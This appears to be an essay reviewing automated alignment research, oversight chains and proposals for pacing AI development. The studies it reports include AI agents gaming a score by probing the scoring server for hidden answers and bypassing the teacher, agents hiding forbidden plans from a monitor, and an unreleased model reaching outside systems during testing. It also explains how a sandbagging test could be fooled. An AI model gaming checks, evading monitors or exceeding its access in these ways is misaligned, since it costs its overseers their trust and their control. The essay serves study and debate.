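*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme of this kind as a series of stages. In each stage, Agent N works with people on how to align Agent N+1 and on the evidence about whether they have succeeded. The stage ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If that probability is high enough, Agent N+1 joins the workforce and helps to assess Agent N+2.

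Like other oversight chains, automated alignment research depends on each capability gap being small enough for the current agent to handle. But its overseers produce methods and tests as well as verdicts. A flawed test can mislead developers about every model they use it on, so it can do more harm than a wrong label in weak-to-strong training, which spoils one example.

### Nine agents and one score

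In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training, with the performance gap recovered (PGR) as their only score. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. In 2023, plain fine-tuning had recovered only about 10% of the gap on this kind of task.

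Each agent had its own sandbox and shared a forum and a code store with the others. A remote server held the correct answers and returned a PGR score for any predictions an agent submitted. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000 of compute and model access, or $22 per agent-hour.

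The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so their final score partly reflects repeated attempts at the test. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large gain, and a developer can add agents at $22 an hour much faster than it can hire researchers.

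The agents' ideas were mostly simple enough for people to follow. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted which examples the strong model treated as alike. The agents did better when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without suggestions, they soon settled on the same few ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times the human baseline. They did worse with a fixed workflow because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before a large one.

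The methods didn't always work on other tasks and models. The best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human baseline. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out Sonnet's judgments too crudely, and they tried only one idea. But they also think the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

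The agents also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some used the scoring server itself to work out hidden answers. These tricks can produce a high PGR without showing how to supervise a stronger model. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

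### Ten failures with public benchmarks

In Anthropic's second study, from August 2026, agents tried to correct bad behaviour in models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read earlier work, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and submitted the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator.

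The evaluator measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on even one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the distance, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is 32%. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

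In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, the best methods closed from 26% of the distance (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in longer, open-ended audits. When agents trained against only one benchmark, their results didn't carry over.

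Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea for every problem, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

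A smaller experiment more closely resembled a real stage of an oversight chain. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested over 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for a weaker overseer, but the capability gap was small, and Sonnet trained Opus against the same audit that produced the final score.

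The study's main safeguard is that it uses benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than anyone's open-ended judgment, to decide whether a method works. The hidden benchmark and the code monitor support this safeguard. In the earlier version, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark decides, "not a fallible human". They later dropped the phrase, which seems right because fallible people chose the benchmarks.

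A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Both monitors were themselves Claude Opus 4.8, though, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

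### Research that nobody can mark

Both studies gave agents problems that a computer could score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the decisive problems in alignment are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a test, such as one for honesty, implies about how a model will behave once it has real power. Another is combining many results into one estimate of risk.

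Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming. Ten papers then report no sign of it, and each finding is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000. But if they all rest on the same theory of how models behave, and would all be wrong together, they count as one paper and the chance is still about 8%. A developer who treated them as independent would then be far too confident, even if every paper were sound by its own standards.

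Human researchers make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model share weights and training data, and because they can produce more papers than anyone can compare. Training for human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others, some of which will be strange. For example, an agent might give a test the filename "scheming_test.py", which the model being tested can read.

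These errors can occur without any agent sabotaging the research. In other sciences, later experiments usually expose such errors, as when they led physicists to give up the aether, the medium that light was supposed to travel through. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the error may be the release of a misaligned model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that this lack of safe feedback could make alignment research slower to automate than capability research.

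Even experts seem to find research proposals hard to judge. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research. Before discussion, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers saw a clear difference and were confident after discussion, and agreement on those was about 77%. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the human choice 60% of the time, and most models' results were hard to distinguish from guessing. Researchers who agree so little before discussion can't provide much of a training signal.

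### Judging the researcher as well as the research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can assess a textbook on string theory by working through its claims, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Most real judgments combine the two. A manager's code review might catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee deliberately hid. The review is good enough if the manager has separate evidence that the employee isn't hiding bugs.

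The same output can also be weaker evidence when it comes from a more capable source. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because few people could invent a story so detailed and consistent, but a superintelligence could. So even if reviewers stay just as good at reading research, a convincing paper becomes weaker evidence as the capability gap widens, and reviewers need to know more about the system that wrote it.

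Developers can study that system by examining its internal workings or by testing how its behaviour generalises. For example, if people can mark physics problems at levels one and two of difficulty but not three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this still doesn't measure performance at level three. They want a theory that predicts generalisation, or a better way to mark the hard problems directly.

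Carlsmith's main reply to the worry about judgment is to first automate the research that is easier to evaluate. Some alignment research aims to improve a measurable score, and much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The remainder is conceptual work, which people can assess only by thinking about it. Large numbers of automated experimenters could improve debate, interpretability and tests for scheming, which would then help people evaluate the conceptual work. He adds that the AI researchers need only match top human experts at first, so reviewers wouldn't yet be judging vastly superhuman work.

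This seems the best available plan, and the two Anthropic studies show its first step is realistic. But ordinary experiments also require judgment. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to assess such fuzzy work. Developers would then have to trust those methods on the tasks where nobody can calculate a PGR.

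### The missing first step

*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* raises a more basic objection, which it describes as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Developers would call a system safe because the assistant that helped to check it was safe, but according to the post, nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant. The inductive argument for oversight chains therefore lacks its base case, a first assistant known to be safe.

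The usual answer to the charge of circularity is that the first assistant is weak enough for people to check themselves, and each assistant can then help check the next. But METR's review of Anthropic's July 2026 models found the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm may be a good tool, but that kind of safety is little evidence that it will judge its successor honestly. Developers also need evidence about its research, and the current evidence mostly covers research that can be scored.

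The post recommends limiting AI to simpler tasks that people feel able to judge. One commenter replied that the danger comes from training systems capable of more, whatever tasks people give them. If such systems exist, people will probably want aligned AIs that can do complicated work to help them survive. That need might lead somebody to attempt the chain even though its base case is still missing.

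### Choosing the next experiment

Automated research also depends on whether agents choose worthwhile experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this separately from coding skill. The tested model described an experiment, and a fixed agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The model then planned the next experiment, with up to 40 hours on a single GPU. Twenty-four human experts did the same eight AI research tasks under the same conditions.

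If the best expert attempt needed 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

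These tasks also gave researchers a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of two Claude models fell to 49% and 40% of its usual level. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human baseline was measured with the score available. But if models improve equally fast with and without a visible score, and the three-month doubling continues, the drop amounts to a delay of only three or four months.

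This result may not apply to alignment research, though it would be good news if it did. The tasks had a hidden score, and the models could guess roughly what it measured, but nobody has such a score for whether a superhuman system is trustworthy. The study also didn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and it found no wholly new ideas in 540 submissions from models or in the experts' submissions.

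In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An agent that works this way could mistake a lucky test result for evidence that a model is safe.

### When capability research speeds up more

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may keep improving but more slowly than capability. Their agents could try about 150 methods per problem because each training run took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need 90 days for 150 trials. More agents would finish sooner, but they would have fewer earlier results to learn from when choosing each trial.

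Suppose a new model needs 180 days of capability research and 180 days of alignment research, done in parallel. Agents then make all of this work ten times faster, except for the share of alignment research that depends on human judgment. Capability research now takes 18 days per model.

| Alignment work still at human speed | Days of alignment research | Models' worth of capability research in that time |
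|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1 |
| 5% | 26 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 99 | 5.5 |

If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, the developer could finish one model and its successor, and be most of the way to a third, by the time the alignment research for the first is ready. Each model may be only a little more capable than the last, but the safety research applies to one nearly two generations old. If researchers deal with one model at a time, they fall further behind with each model.

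The delay would do less harm if researchers could reuse alignment methods on later models. The August methods still worked on models several times larger, but the April method made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Carlsmith also notes that poor evaluation will slow capability research, which gives companies a strong reason to improve evaluation. But he warns that the solutions may arrive too late in an intelligence explosion, and that a mistake in capability research usually leads only to a failed training run.

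Automation could also leave the research lopsided. Agents can make hundreds of attempts to fix any failure that has a benchmark, but they have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or was too rare in weaker models for anyone to have written a test. A developer might then have excellent scores on ten known problems and almost no research on an eleventh that first appears in the next model.

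## Can the gap be kept small on purpose?

Developers partly choose both the capability gap and the cycle time. People can keep up with a chain only if AI progress during a proper check stays within the gap the overseer can handle. A stronger overseer can handle a larger gap or finish its checks sooner, and slower research reduces the progress made during each check. Smaller steps have none of these effects, so they help only if the developer has time to check each one.

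### Training a model to oversee

A developer can strengthen an overseer in straightforward ways, such as giving it more computing time for each judgment, tools for running code, or access to the new model's internal activations. More time to reason seems to help. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the model learned to fool the judge sooner when the researchers restricted the judge's reasoning.

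Transluce, an AI research organisation, wants to train a model specifically for the job. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, describes an assistant that could tell people when a model sandbags (deliberately does badly on a test), or whether its written reasoning really led to its answer. The training has three parts:

1. The assistant learns to predict the results of a large and varied collection of experiments on one model, the subject model.
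2. It practises harder oversight tasks through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can verify.
3. Fine-tuning teaches it to turn questions in ordinary language into experiments.

Each experiment is a Python program that changes the subject model's input, activations or weights and measures the effect. To test for sandbagging, the program has one model write 20 tasks of a certain type. The subject model does each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program counts this as sandbagging. A trained assistant could suggest types of task likely to produce that result, and a person could run the program to check.

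This might let a fairly weak overseer handle a large gap, because finding bad behaviour is usually much harder than confirming it. Steinhardt argues that the training data can't be wrong, because the answers come from running programs rather than human labels.

But a program can measure the wrong thing. Suppose a model loses 3 points whenever it suspects a test, which it does in every labelled run and 96% of the unlabelled runs. The measured difference between the two kinds of run is then 3 × 4%, or 0.12 points, and the program finds no sandbagging. Experiments on the model's activations, which the plan allows for, might reveal the suspicion, but researchers would have to think of running them.

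So far Steinhardt has shown how to write many oversight questions as programs. The rest is a plan to scale up in stages, so that the team can tell at each stage whether it is on track. He compares this to the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Earlier work at Transluce gives some reason for hope, because a specialised model built from Llama-8B was better at describing which inputs activate a given neuron than GPT-4, which was probably about ten times larger.

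An overseer like this mainly helps with jumps in capability, because its skill comes from experiments on the new model and it doesn't need to be nearly as capable. It helps with rapid progress only if the team can repeat the experiments and retrain the overseer within each cycle. Developers would also be wise to keep some of its checks out of the new model's training, or the model may learn to get around them.

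### Limiting the size of a step

Checkpoints could serve as intermediate overseers. In the earlier example, a training run multiplies effective compute 128 times in 100 days. A developer could pause it at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting level and again at the end, review the model for 30 days each time, and let each approved checkpoint supervise the next part. The gap would never exceed fourfold, but the run would take 220 days. Engels and colleagues also found that more steps aren't always better.

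A smaller model of the same generation is another possible overseer. If a new training technique caused the jump, the smaller model benefited from it too, unlike the previous generation. But it may have learned the same bad habits as the larger model. Both kinds of overseer deal with jumps in capability, but neither gives people more time.

Anthropic's first safety framework came close to a rule about steps. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the original 2023 policy, which required tests for the next level of dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. In 2024 Anthropic changed the testing trigger to a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining.

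A fourfold increase in effective compute takes about seven months at 3.5 doublings a year and about seven weeks at 14, so a rule based on compute makes tests more frequent as research speeds up. Under a calendar rule, the interval between tests stays fixed, and at the faster pace effective compute would grow 128-fold in six months. But the 2023 rule limited only how much a model's effective compute could grow without a test. A model that passed tests at 4, 16 and 64 times its starting compute could continue to 128 times with the same overseer.

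The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July centres on a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and external review. When Anthropic introduced the roadmap and reports, GovAI welcomed their transparency in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds instead. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the risks have been sufficiently reduced, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had yet to specify its response to Critical capabilities. Thresholds can be used to identify a dangerous model however it gained its capabilities, but they don't stop a model from going from below High to Critical in a single step.

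As its models reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities in August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal testing.

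### A common limit

None of these rules caps how much more capable a new model may be than its overseer. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something closer to a cap, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, presented as a possible way to coordinate a slowdown. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The central idea, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is that developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

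This could address both sudden jumps in capability and the speed of progress, because each step would be taken only once a better overseer was available. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

Comparing labs is difficult because their models divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,500, the first scores 0.77 per token, while the second scores 0.67 and appears to have crossed the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Measuring per character would fix this particular problem.

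More seriously, perplexity reflects only the gains from pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, so a limit on perplexity alone would have counted it as almost no step. Compute is also a flawed measure, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using it more efficiently. A workable limit would probably also need direct tests of capability.

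### Slower methods and longer cycles

Irving told 80,000 Hours that alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than methods that don't. A lab in an all-out race can't easily use a method that is two to ten times slower, but it might use one during a temporary pause, when it could also move resources from capabilities to safety.

A method that is twice as slow sets a developer back one doubling of effective compute, and one that is ten times slower sets it back about 3.3. At 3.5 doublings a year, those setbacks equal roughly three and a half and eleven months of the field's progress. A developer with a lead that long could use the method without falling behind. Any other developer needs its rivals to slow down too, which is why Christiano wrote in 2018 that a scheme ten times slower than its competitors was almost totally doomed. Irving thinks even a little pressure from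 governments could be enough. His proposal addresses both speed and jumps, because the pause gives people time and the better method may work across a wider gap.

Christiano argued to Patel that labs should pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He worries that if a lab builds very powerful AI and holds it back for safety reasons, somebody may steal the model or the techniques behind it. Once a rival has either, the lab may be unable to slow down even if it sees its models going wrong.

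Such a pause would also shrink the steps. In the estimates that Shah and colleagues cite, computing power accounts for two of the 3.5 doublings a year and algorithms for the other 1.5. Without better algorithms, a six-month step would shrink from a 3.4-fold increase to a doubling. If AI-run research raised the total to 14 doublings a year, all of the increase coming from algorithms, the pause would bring it back down to two. So the pause would help with both the gap and the pace, though hardware would continue to improve.

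### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposes legislation based on five principles. Three (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies) would mostly strengthen oversight. The other two are pacing the frontier and setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.

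The proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would add only 84 days in total, even if AI needed six more generations to get beyond human control and research stood still during each wait.

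Research would continue during the wait, because the rule still allows the use of older models. If the new model does research twice as fast as the old one, the old model can do in 14 days what the new one would do in seven, so the wait delays research by only seven days.

| New model's research speed relative to the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
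|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

The rule does set a minimum cycle time. If each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. People also get that long to examine a model before it can influence its successor. Fourteen days is less than half of the 30-day review in the earlier example, and METR took 97 days to give its verdict on Anthropic's July models. The wait slows the cycle but doesn't limit how far ahead of its overseer the new model may be.

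Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The delay is a small version of what Christiano recommends, and it shows that a developer can use such time productively.

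### What slowing down could cost

Competition is the most common reason for not slowing down alone. Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other rivals will do the same. Competition can also weaken safety frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's updated framework could allow it to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

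Irving accepts that a slowdown wouldn't affect American and Chinese labs equally, but he thinks fewer than ten people would have to agree to make one happen. If one lab slowed down first, the others might be more willing to follow. He thinks the lab leaders' preference for acting only together has some merit but is also very convenient for them.

The risk of theft can be used to argue both for and against pausing. A lab that pauses with poor security may lose its lead to whoever steals its model, and could then face a less careful rival. Christiano sees this as a reason to pause early, when there is less to steal.

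Agreements between companies may also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had acknowledged that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. A company that decides on its own to wait makes no such agreement, and legislation could require all of them to wait without one.

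But Amodei may not be the right person to design the rules. Karpf (2026) doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should regulate itself, and objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that by December Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

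Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. Irving would also accept later benefits in exchange for lower risk. He expects people to keep finding new uses for existing models for up to ten years, even if nobody trained another one, though he admits that stronger models would do more.

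A pause could also widen the gap. Suppose developers who normally train a new model every six months stop for a year, while chips and ideas keep improving at 3.5 doublings a year. Each new model would normally have 3.4 times the effective compute of the last, but the first one after the pause could have 38 times as much, because it could draw on 18 months of progress. The old overseer would then face a far wider gap than without the pause. Developers could instead cover the same distance in three steps of 3.4 times each, reviewing every model before it oversees the next, provided that they agree to this before the pause ends, when everyone will be in a hurry to catch up.
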